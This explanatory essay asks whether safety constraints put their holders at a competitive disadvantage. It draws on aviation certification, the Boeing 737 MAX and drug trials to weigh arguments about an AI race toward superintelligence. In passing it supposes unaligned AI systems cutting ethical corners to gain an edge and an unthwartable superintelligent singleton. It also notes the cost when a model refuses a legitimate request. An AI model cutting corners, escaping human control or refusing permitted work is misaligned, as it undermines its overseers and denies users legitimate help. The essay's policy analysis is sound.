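# Safety Constraints and Competitive Loss in High-Stakes Technologies, and What They Suggest About Superintelligence

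## What it means for a safety constraint to cost nothing in competition

A safety constraint is a rule, test or device that limits how people build or use a technology to prevent harm. Regulators must approve an airliner's design before it can enter service, and a new drug has to pass trials in human patients. Some nuclear weapons carry coded locks, and soldiers have orders about when they may fire. Each of these constraints takes money, time or performance from whoever accepts it, but it may or may not cause a competitive loss, meaning a fall in position relative to rivals. Economists have studied this difference in ordinary industries for decades, and it is now central to an argument about artificial intelligence.

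### The dispute about controlled superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether states might halt superintelligence development out of self-interest, limits the comparison to economically relevant domains. A controlled superintelligence is one that humans can direct, limit, correct and stop. This control is a set of safety constraints: people need time to check what the system proposes, some actions are off limits, and somebody can switch the system off. A less constrained rival is a competing AI, or its owner, that is not under the same constraints.

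One side holds that the controlled system must lose. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, describes the worry that if aligned AI systems, which act on human values, have to compete with unaligned ones, at least one of the unaligned systems will cut ethical corners and gain an edge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the people in charge, arguing that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will be outpaced by competitors who allow it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that speeding up is plausibly a dominant choice, one that does better whatever the others do, because it brings a first-mover advantage if competitors hold back and avoids obsolescence if they accelerate.

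That argument depends heavily on the value of being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market and its regulation. Kokotajlo also thought it plausible that cutting corners gains little, in which case it would decide the outcome only if competition were extremely intense.

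The other side replies that airlines and drug makers accepted strict limits and prospered. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls races to the bottom on safety extremely common in industrial history. Steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation all went through one. According to the essay, these races ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of their own poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race either, since accidents from careless adoption mostly hurt the country that allows them. They note that nuclear weapons set off an arms race but nuclear power did not.

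Armed forces are also part of this reply, since some have put locks on their own nuclear weapons and restrained their own soldiers more than the law of war requires. But the essay explicitly excludes military AI, so the military half of the case needs separate evidence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of the essay's premises, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Everyone in this exchange can accept that airlines did well. The main question is whether anything could impose the same burden on a less constrained rival, and do so in time.

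Both sides imagine several competitors. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the alternative, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A safety constraint could use up some of a singleton's resources, but it could not make the singleton lose to a rival, because there would be none. A singleton could also hold everyone under it to the same rules. The danger for a constrained competitor is that someone else becomes the singleton first. Bostrom notes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. If that happened before the constraint's benefits arrived, the constrained competitor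 would never get them.

### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with building a safer version of a system instead of a less safe one. Writers on AI often call it an alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe version performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, the safe version is useless.

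*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the AI researcher Jan Leike, divides the burden of aligning a model into lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment. Leike measures lost performance by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative. In human evaluations, people preferred a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to the untuned GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. That comparison doesn't include what users lose when a model refuses a legitimate request.

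How much a given safety tax weakens a project's competitive position depends on the contest. Kokotajlo separates competition on performance, on cost and on date. If the first to finish wins outright, a project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In a market that changes over decades, the same delay would hardly matter, but a lasting difference in price would matter a great deal. The effect also depends on how long the tax lasts. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that need to be solved only once from those, like computer security, that require new spending with every advance.

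### Three results

A safety constraint can leave its holder in one of three positions.

A safety constraint may pay for itself by preventing accidents, lawsuits or lost customers that would cost a company more than the constraint does. A purely selfish owner would then adopt it without being told to, and a rival that skipped it would fall behind.

A safety constraint may cost money but bind all rivals equally. Their expenses then rise together, and prices rise or profits shrink, but their ranking stays roughly the same.

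A safety constraint may also put the party that follows it at a competitive disadvantage. That party bears a burden that at least one rival does not, and the rival wins the customers or the battles.

A safety constraint causes no competitive disadvantage if it benefits whoever adopts it at least as much as it burdens them, or if it burdens all rivals equally. The first kind is more durable because it needs no enforcement and survives the arrival of an unscrupulous newcomer. The second lasts only as long as somebody can hold every rival to it, and it isn't always obvious who the rivals are. For example, a rule that burdens all of one country's airlines equally may still send passengers to the railways or to a foreign carrier.

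### Savage's cost formula

Whether a measure pays for itself is a matter of arithmetic, and the economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, sets it out for airlines. For a typical flight,

expected safety cost = e(S) + (1 − S)D

S is the chance that the flight does not crash, so 1 − S is the chance that it does. The term e(S) is what the airline spends per flight to prevent crashes, through better pilots, more training, proper rest, maintenance and safety equipment. D is the airline's own loss from a typical crash. It includes the damaged aircraft, lost staff time, medical expenses and legally required compensation, as well as later losses from higher insurance premiums, passengers who stay away and investors who want a better return. D excludes harm that the airline never pays for, directly or indirectly.

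Savage assumes that each further gain in safety costs more than the one before, so the prevention cost curve, e(S), bends upward. Expected crash losses, (1 − S)D, fall in a straight line as S rises. The sum of the two is a U-shaped curve.

The bottom of the U is where e′(S), the slope of the prevention curve, equals D. If the airline raises S by a tiny amount, prevention costs rise by e′(S) times that amount and expected crash losses fall by D times that amount. The extra safety therefore saves more than it costs as long as e′(S) is smaller than D, and costs more than it saves once e′(S) exceeds D. Savage notes that no rational airline would operate below the point where the two are equal, because by adding safety it could both lower its costs and become more attractive to passengers. A rule that requires no more than this level of safety costs a well-run airline nothing.

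Society usually loses more in a crash than the airline does, so the best level of safety is higher on the curve when D is society's whole loss. Safety improvements between the airline's best level and society's are worth buying for society as a whole but not for the airline, and most hard cases fall in this range.

The formula simplifies the airline business. Savage doubts that airlines know their own prevention curve, since accidents tend to follow from chains of failures and nobody can say exactly how much one more layer of defense helps. Prevention also costs money now, while the crash it prevents might have come years later, so a company close to bankruptcy may prefer to save the money.

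### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a safety measure costs $50 a flight and cuts the risk of a crash by one in ten million. A crash costs the airline $200 million and costs society, including the airline, $1 billion.

The measure saves the airline one ten-millionth of $200 million, or $20 a flight, in expected losses. It saves society one ten-millionth of $1 billion, or $100 a flight. Since the measure costs $50 a flight, society gains $50, but the airline loses $30, or 20 cents for each of 150 passengers.

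The measure costs $500 million per crash avoided ($50 divided by one ten-millionth), which is more than the airline loses from a crash but less than society loses. If the airline's private loss rose to $600 million, the measure would save it $60 a flight and leave it $10 ahead. The constraint would then pay for itself, even though the risk, the equipment and the price were unchanged.

### Why an industry can thrive under a rule that would ruin one firm

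A net cost of twenty cents a passenger would not ruin an airline, but a hundred such measures would cost it $3,000 a flight, or $20 a passenger. Passengers cannot see the difference in risk, and Savage argues that they will not pay for safety they do not notice. On a route where travelers sort flights by price, an airline that bore this cost alone would lose customers until it dropped the measures or closed.

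If a regulator requires every airline to adopt the hundred measures, they all bear the $20 cost, and none can undercut the others by leaving the measures out. Fares rise and some people stay at home. Savage acknowledges that a minimum standard can price the poorest travelers out of the market. Those who still fly have no new reason to switch airlines. The airlines may even benefit, because a crash at one tends to frighten passengers away from the others as well.

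Askell and colleagues describe the situation without the regulator as a collective action problem, in which all the firms would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by defecting. If every firm cuts safety to gain speed, they finish in much the same order as if none had, but with more dangerous products. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not adopt alone. Microsoft did something close to this in 2018, when it called for regulation requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition technology.

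The other remedy is to raise the private loss, as in the move from $200 million to $600 million. Courts can do this by awarding damages, regulators by imposing fines, and customers by refusing to buy. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug makers do not race to the bottom is that liability, market forces, regulation and self-regulation have together made safety failures expensive for the firm that causes them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, accept this account but find little of the same pressure on AI companies. Most AI applications need little or no approval, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to judge how safe a system is.

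Liability is also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm leaves D unchanged. Askell and colleagues make this point about catastrophic AI failures, the ones that matter most here.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a similar argument about states. It treats the cost of losing control of a superintelligence as the key variable and finds that, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in a state's own interest. The paper quotes the opposing view of AEI, an American think tank, that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The airline calculation only partly applies to states, because an airline that buys a safety measure protects its own flights, while a state that stops building superintelligence is still exposed to a rival's loss of control.

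The division between private and shared returns also appears in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which models the evolution of families of AI systems that compete to multiply. A family that helps humans gives up some of its own growth, while the benefits may reach every family, including those that don't help. When the benefits are shared this way, helping dies out. It can survive if humans reward the helpers in particular, for example by restoring them first after a breakdown that hits many systems at once. That advantage disappears when humans cannot tell which systems have helped, or when the systems no longer need humans to restore them.

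### What to establish about each case

A regulated business such as an airline may prosper because of a safety constraint, in spite of it, or because its competitors bear the same one, so its prosperity alone does not show what effect the constraint had. Telling these cases apart requires four facts. The first is who imposed the constraint, because a regulator that controls entry to a market can bind rivals that a single firm or army cannot. The second is how much money, time and performance the constrained party lost, and how much of that it recovered. The third is whether rivals accepted the same limit, evaded it or moved to a place where it did not apply. The fourth is when the constraint became an advantage, if it ever did, because a firm can go out of business before its caution becomes profitable.

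## Aircraft certification as one entry requirement for every competitor

A regulator approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. Certification is an entry requirement, meaning a test that every product must pass before anyone may sell or use it in a given market. Boeing, Airbus and any newcomer face the same test. In the United States, much of the pressure for federal rules came from the businesses that would have to follow them.

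### Why aviation businesses asked for rules

In the early 1920s the United States had no national policy on civil aviation. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes new airlines struggling with a skeptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and no system of airports or airways. A careful airline could do little about public skepticism on its own, because passengers had no good way to tell its aircraft from a careless operator's. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that people with commercial interests in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards. Another FAA history reports that industry leaders thought the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action.

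The Kelly Act of 1925, which subsidized private airmail routes, strengthened the demand for federal regulation by drawing large investors into aviation. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers that not quite accurate, because aircraft manufacturers distrusted one another, the aviation lobby often failed to agree on anything, and defenders of states' rights opposed federal control.

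The aviation industry wanted government help as well as regulation. The Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on May 20, 1926, required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates, investigate accidents, establish airways and run navigation aids. By mid-1929 government radio beacons marked a continuous course from Omaha to New York. Because the same act provided both the rules and this infrastructure, airlines' support for it does not prove that they would have welcomed the rules alone.

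William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had helped write the act, became the first federal aviation regulator and issued the first regulations on December 31, 1926. Every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a license and an identification number, and its pilots and mechanics needed licenses too. Those who applied by May 1, 1927 could continue as before until July 1 while they waited for a decision. Those who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. In March 1927 MacCracken's office issued Type Certificate No. 1 to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane.

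Federal licensing did not cover flights within a single state, which Congress left to the states, but everyone on the airways had to follow the federal traffic rules. The act also made one agency responsible for both running the airways and investigating accidents that its own work might have helped cause. Downs reports that this conflict of interest eventually led to an independent investigator.

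### From application to continuing airworthiness

A manufacturer now begins certification by applying to the FAA, or to the equivalent authority in its own country. The application date normally determines which edition of the safety standards the design must meet. An application for an airliner is valid for five years, and a project that takes longer may have to meet newer standards.

The manufacturer and the regulator then agree on the certification basis, which is the list of standards that apply to the design, plus special conditions for any feature those standards do not cover. They also agree on how the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each standard, whether by calculation, inspection, ground test or flight test.

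Most of the work in certification is proving that the aircraft meets the requirements. For at least three seconds, the wing must hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A full load of passengers and crew must be able to leave the cabin within 90 seconds using half the exits. Engineers must show that any system failure preventing a safe flight and landing is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about one chance in a billion per flight hour. Test pilots from the manufacturer and the regulator fly the aircraft, and if the results satisfy the regulator, it issues the type certificate.

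A type certificate covers only the design. To build copies, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires it to show that its factory can reliably reproduce the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. After delivery, the manufacturer must report serious faults, and the regulator can ground the whole fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator to inspect, repair or change the aircraft.

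Certification usually takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a changed version of an existing one. The cost is harder to state because manufacturers would do some of the same engineering anyway, but estimates for an airliner run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Delay can cost far more. According to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), Boeing introduced the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of its best-selling jet, in 2017 and at one point expected to deliver the first in 2023. When the FAA approved it on October 20, 2026, Boeing had 1,555 unfilled orders for it. Boeing expects deliveries to begin in 2027. Airbus's competing A321neo entered service in 2017.

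### How one approval opens many markets

A certificate would be much less useful if every country repeated all the tests. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognize one another's airworthiness certificates as long as the standards behind them meet an international minimum. For new designs, regulators have also made agreements for validation, in which one authority accepts most of another's findings and examines selected points itself. The MAX 10 went through this process in Canada. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported on December 3, in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, that Transport Canada expected to approve it within weeks, which would allow the first delivery to the Canadian airline WestJet.

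The same arrangement keeps out rivals that lack a recognized approval. In 2022 China's regulator certified the C919, which the state-owned manufacturer COMAC built to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Chinese airlines could then fly it, but the certificate did not admit it to Europe or the United States. In 2025 the head of the European regulator estimated that European approval would take another three to six years. COMAC cannot avoid needing these approvals by moving its factory, because each country controls which aircraft its airlines may operate. A shipowner, by contrast, can often choose which country's rules a vessel follows by registering it there.

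For an established manufacturer, certification is therefore an advantage as well as a cost. It bars unsafe competitors and also slows down safe ones that lack the money or experience to get through the process.

A regulator's recognition of another's certification depends on trust, which it can withdraw. In March 2019, after the second fatal crash of a 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. When the FAA cleared the MAX to return in 2020, its decision applied only to US airlines and US-registered aircraft, and other authorities had to decide for themselves. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until 2023.

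### Whether the market alone would have made flying safe

Airlines and manufacturers might have made aircraft safe without these rules, because crashes frighten customers and investors. Two studies from the 1980s measured how much a crash costs the companies involved.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared the number of passengers US airlines carried after a crash with an estimate of how many they would have carried without it. They found little or no effect on demand before 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes, and weak signs of one afterward. Savage puts their estimate of the loss, from data for 1960 to 1985, at about 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic. They also found that share prices fell by a statistically significant amount after a crash, but the fall was small compared with the total harm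 to society. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall in share value as $4.5 million, while the lost demand came to about $40 million for an average-sized airline. Lost revenue is not the same as lost profit, which may explain part of the gap.

These figures may understate how much passengers care about safety. Savage notes that an airline may cut fares after a crash, so some travelers stay only because tickets are cheaper. Passengers may also have kept flying because they trusted the FAA to stop a dangerous airline, and they might react more strongly without such a regulator. Savage also reports a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999 that found a larger response. After a crash, the airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average, and its rivals lost about 5 percent for a time.

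Manufacturers lose money too. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, used stock market data to estimate how much value they lost after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the structural integrity of the aircraft. The average loss was $21.3 million. Chalk tried to separate the costs of regulation and lawsuits from the reaction of customers, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss, which supports a role for market forces. But the estimate covers only crashes that cast doubt on the aircraft, and it measures the losses investors expected, which may differ from the actual losses. The average loss is also small relative to the harm. If such a crash killed 100 people, the manufacturer would lose $213,000 per death.

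Both studies therefore point to the gap between private and social losses in Savage's cost formula. Insurance did little to close that gap because, as Moses and Savage explain, insurers usually set premiums by the whole industry's record, so an airline saved little by being careful.

After fare and route controls ended in 1978, airlines competed harder on price while the safety rules stayed in force. Moses and Savage found that the accident rate of large jet airlines was 36 percent lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78, although many people had expected airlines to cut corners. They also found reports of less experienced pilots and more postponed maintenance, and they warn that counts of serious accidents can miss a decline in safety that has not yet caused a disaster. The episode suggests that an industry can compete hard on price above a legal minimum for safety without becoming more dangerous,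 but it doesn't show what would have happened without that minimum.

### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Mainstream US airlines have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart, and they hardly ever mention safety in advertisements, although economic theory gives them a reason to differ in safety. Savage shows that if one airline sold very safe flights at a high price and another sold less safe flights at a low price, they would compete less directly and both could earn more than if they offered the same product.

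Savage attributes this mainly to passengers' inability to see differences in risk. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, and their causes are often so unusual that passengers may learn little about an airline from a crash. Training and maintenance records are hard to obtain. Advertising safety would not solve the problem, because talk of crashes may put people off flying altogether. An airline can attract customers more easily with a better schedule or a frequent-flier program. Legal minimums narrow the range of safety further by removing the least safe options.

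Savage thinks most airlines do more than the bare minimum for safety, even though passengers cannot judge it well, because travelers can still recognize a notoriously bad airline. People also dread air crashes far more than most other risks, since they expect a crash to kill them and can do nothing to prevent it.

Financial trouble may weaken these restraints, but the evidence is mixed. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that a fall in profitability from average to one standard deviation below it was associated with a 7.5 percent higher accident rate. The link held only for small and medium-sized airlines. Among smaller Canadian airlines, higher profit margins were associated with more accidents, but airlines whose debts exceeded their assets also had worse safety records.

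### Hunt's interviews on automation

Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a race to the bottom among aviation companies as they began to adopt AI, using interviews with practitioners and an analysis of how companies were using automation. Gupta (2020) reports in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* that Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety. Companies were using AI for tasks such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, but were holding back from using it for flight control. The military avionics sector appeared even more cautious than the commercial one.

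The industry also discouraged rivalry over safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. A manufacturer that undermines confidence in its rival's aircraft may also undermine confidence in flying, and airlines often own aircraft from both manufacturers.

Hunt studied an industry that had barely started to use AI, and people who work in it have reasons to describe it as careful. The pattern has continued, mostly because regulators have not opened the most dangerous uses to competition. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), who also interviewed aviation experts, report that regulators still ban machine learning during flight and allow AI only in tasks unrelated to safety, but plan to permit more.

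The cost and shortage of pilots create pressure to go further. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets* describes two decades of research into replacing one of the two pilots with an automated system. It also describes specialists' warnings that this would remove the checks pilots provide for each other. African Pilot (2026) reports that two pilots' associations want AI to remain a support tool, with command and final decisions left to people. Pilots have jobs to protect as well as passengers, but their motives don't affect whether losing those checks would be dangerous. Hunt's conclusion will face a harder test when regulators approve a use of AI that saves airlines large sums.

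### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rivalry can also weaken an entry requirement without removing it. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new engines that burned about 15 percent less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought mainly from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but chose to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, and launched the 737 MAX in August 2011.

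That choice shortened certification. Boeing needed only an amended type certificate, so it could keep much of the older certification basis. It could also promise airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would need little retraining. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. A conspicuous design change could therefore cost Boeing money and cause delays.

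The larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down automatically. As first built, MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and key FAA staff did not know how much Boeing had increased MCAS's power during development.

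Boeing employees had done much of the checking. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer do certification work on its behalf. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything, and these employees know the aircraft well, but their careers depend on the company whose work they approve. In Boeing's internal 2016 survey of these employees, which a U.S. House committee later published, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure.

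Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. US airlines could not fly the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing had to change the software and meet the other requirements of an FAA airworthiness directive before the airlines could resume service.

In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and higher production costs. It later agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, although part of that sum was compensation it had already counted. In 2019 Airbus delivered 863 airliners and Boeing 380.

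Both companies had faced the same entry requirement, and Boeing lost ground because it had weakened the requirement for itself. But the shortcut first helped Boeing defend its market for more than seven years, during which airlines ordered about 5,000 of the aircraft. The eventual loss, about $9 billion per crash, was more than a hundred times Chalk's average, even after adjusting for inflation. Much of the difference arose because regulators grounded the whole fleet, which stopped Boeing from delivering new aircraft. A company that expected only the market's usual reaction would have badly underestimated its potential loss.

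### FAA oversight of Boeing up to late 2026

In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month. According to Fortune (2025), the FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations, including the panel blowout.

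A fine of that size is trivial for a company that sells aircraft for tens of millions of dollars each. The production limit mattered more because it could hold back sales for as long as the FAA was dissatisfied. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA gradually raised the limit to 47 a month by the summer of 2026. Other factors also slowed Boeing. *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in October that Boeing had delivered 367 of the jets in nine months, about 41 a month, and would need until 2027 to show that it could sustain 47.

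The FAA has also returned much of the checking to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the two sets of inspections produced comparable results, and that the FAA gave Boeing back full authority over certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026. FAA inspectors continue to audit the factories. The results are reassuring about production, although Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. The inspections also checked whether individual aircraft matched the approved design, while the two MAX crashes came from a fault in the design itself.

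The FAA has become slower to grant approvals and has set more requirements for them. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) notes that approval of the MAX 10 triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Under a law that Congress passed in 2022, these include a better way of checking the angle measurements that misled MCAS. Boeing has also opened another 737 assembly line, in Everett, Washington. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA had added the line to the factory's production certificate but still had to finish an audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from it.

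### The accident record and its causes

Higgins reports in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. For US airlines alone, the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), another edition of Higgins's article, puts a passenger's risk of dying at less than 1 in 98 million.

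Certification is only one reason flying has become safer since 1968. Type certificates had already existed for forty years by then, so their existence alone does not explain the improvement. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Radar and satellite navigation helped crews know where they were, and warning systems alerted them when they were flying toward high ground or another aircraft. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, so analysts can find a hazard before it kills anyone. Higgins considers that anonymity essential because people might otherwise keep quiet.

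Savage cites a study by Barnett, which found that the risk of death per flight in 2000–07 was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditional first-world countries and 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the least safe group of developing countries. Many of these airlines flew the same certified Boeing and Airbus designs, so most of the seventeenfold gap must come from factors such as training, maintenance, air traffic control and local inspection. Poorer airlines also tended to fly older aircraft, however.

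Rules and technology are hard to separate completely, because regulators often spread an invention by requiring it. The FAA ordered large airliners to carry ground proximity warning systems in the 1970s, and some airlines would have waited without the order. Safety rules for operators also appear to have helped. Moses and Savage describe a dramatic fall in accidents among small US commuter airlines after the government tightened the rules for them, though the accident rate jumped again in 1987.

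The MAX gives a rough idea of how much harm scrutiny of a design can prevent. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct MCAS. That one flaw, which certification had missed, could have killed more than two thousand people, even on aircraft with modern engines and navigation and crews who could report what went wrong.

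## Drug trials as proof of a quality that buyers cannot judge

Patients often cannot tell whether a drug worked. People recover from many illnesses without treatment, and a patient who gets worse on a drug might have got worse faster without it. Airline passengers cannot see how likely a crash is, but they at least know at the end of the flight that the aircraft worked.

Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, explain that a drug's benefits and risks are not obvious, can differ between patients, and become clear only in controlled studies of large groups. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of patients recover from an illness without treatment and 70 percent recover with a new drug. A doctor who gives the drug to 20 patients should expect 14 recoveries instead of 12, but chance often moves the count by two or more in either direction. In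 a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 patients and a dummy pill to another 1,000, the expected difference is 100 recoveries, nearly five times the typical variation due to chance.

Rare harms are even harder to notice. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, most doctors will never see a case. Even a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has only about a one-in-four chance of including a case.

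### How required trials can raise demand

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how this kind of ignorance can shrink a market, and the same reasoning applies to drugs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the drugs on sale work. A working drug is worth $100 to a patient and a useless one nothing, so a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $50. A company that needs $70 to cover its research on a working drug will leave the market, while the sellers of useless pills stay. Buyers then have reason to pay even less.

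Now suppose the law requires trials that add $10 to the cost of each treatment and keep the useless drugs off the market. Buyers will pay up to $100, and the company that needs $80 can stay in business. The safety constraint costs $10 but raises the price buyers will pay by $50.

A company could run and publish trials even if no law required it, but buyers would still have to judge whether it had designed them honestly. Danzon and Keuffel describe drug evaluation as a public good, because once an expert agency has done it, every doctor can use the result. Medical journals, insurers and a company's reputation also provide some of this information, so how much a legal requirement helps is an empirical question.

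### The laws of 1938 and 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false claims of curative effects on labels but did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs were safe or effective. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The following year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could go ahead unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

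Congress began hearings on the drug industry in the late 1950s over high prices, heavy advertising and drugs that might not work. They might have led to little without thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept asking for better safety data, so the drug was still under review in the United States when doctors discovered the harm.

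The 1938 safety law had therefore kept thalidomide off the American market, so the disaster did not show that regulators also needed to check whether drugs worked. It did show that the FDA had little control over the testing of unapproved drugs on patients. The company seeking approval had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 dealt with both issues. A company now had to prove that its drug worked, usually through controlled trials. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the FDA generally interpreted the law as requiring at least two successful trials. Before testing a drug in people, the company had to submit an investigational new drug application (IND) with the results of animal tests and a plan for the human tests. The amendments also ended automatic approval, extended FDA control over manufacturing,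 and limited advertising to uses that the FDA had approved.

### The three phases

A company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals. In phase 1, typically 20 to 100 volunteers take it so researchers can look for obvious harm and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Researchers usually assign the patients at random and hide from both patients and doctors who is receiving the drug, so that expectations do not distort the results. Danzon and Keuffel note that phase 3 began as a test of whether a drug works, but regulators have expanded it to look for rare harms and harms that build up over years of use.

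The times and success rates below are for drug programs from 2011 to 2020 and come from an analysis by BIO, the US biotechnology industry's main lobby, and two partner firms. The costs are averages in 2013 dollars from a 2016 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues.

| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that pass | Average cost per drug tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
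| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | 91% | not estimated |

Together these stages take 10.5 years, and about 8 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. For each approval, about 13 drugs enter phase 1, seven enter phase 2 and two enter phase 3. At the average costs in the table, the trials of all these drugs total about $1.2 billion, and the successful drug accounts for only $340 million of that.

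Estimates of the full cost of a new drug also include laboratory work and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. DiMasi and colleagues put the full cost at $2.6 billion, using company data that outsiders cannot check. A 2020 study based on public financial filings found an average of $1.3 billion.

Only part of this expense is a safety tax. Companies would run some trials anyway, to avoid lawsuits and wasting money on marketing a drug that doctors later abandon. Most of the expense comes from drugs that fail, and a trial usually reveals a drug's failure rather than causing it. Without the trial, patients would have borne some of the loss by buying and taking the drug.

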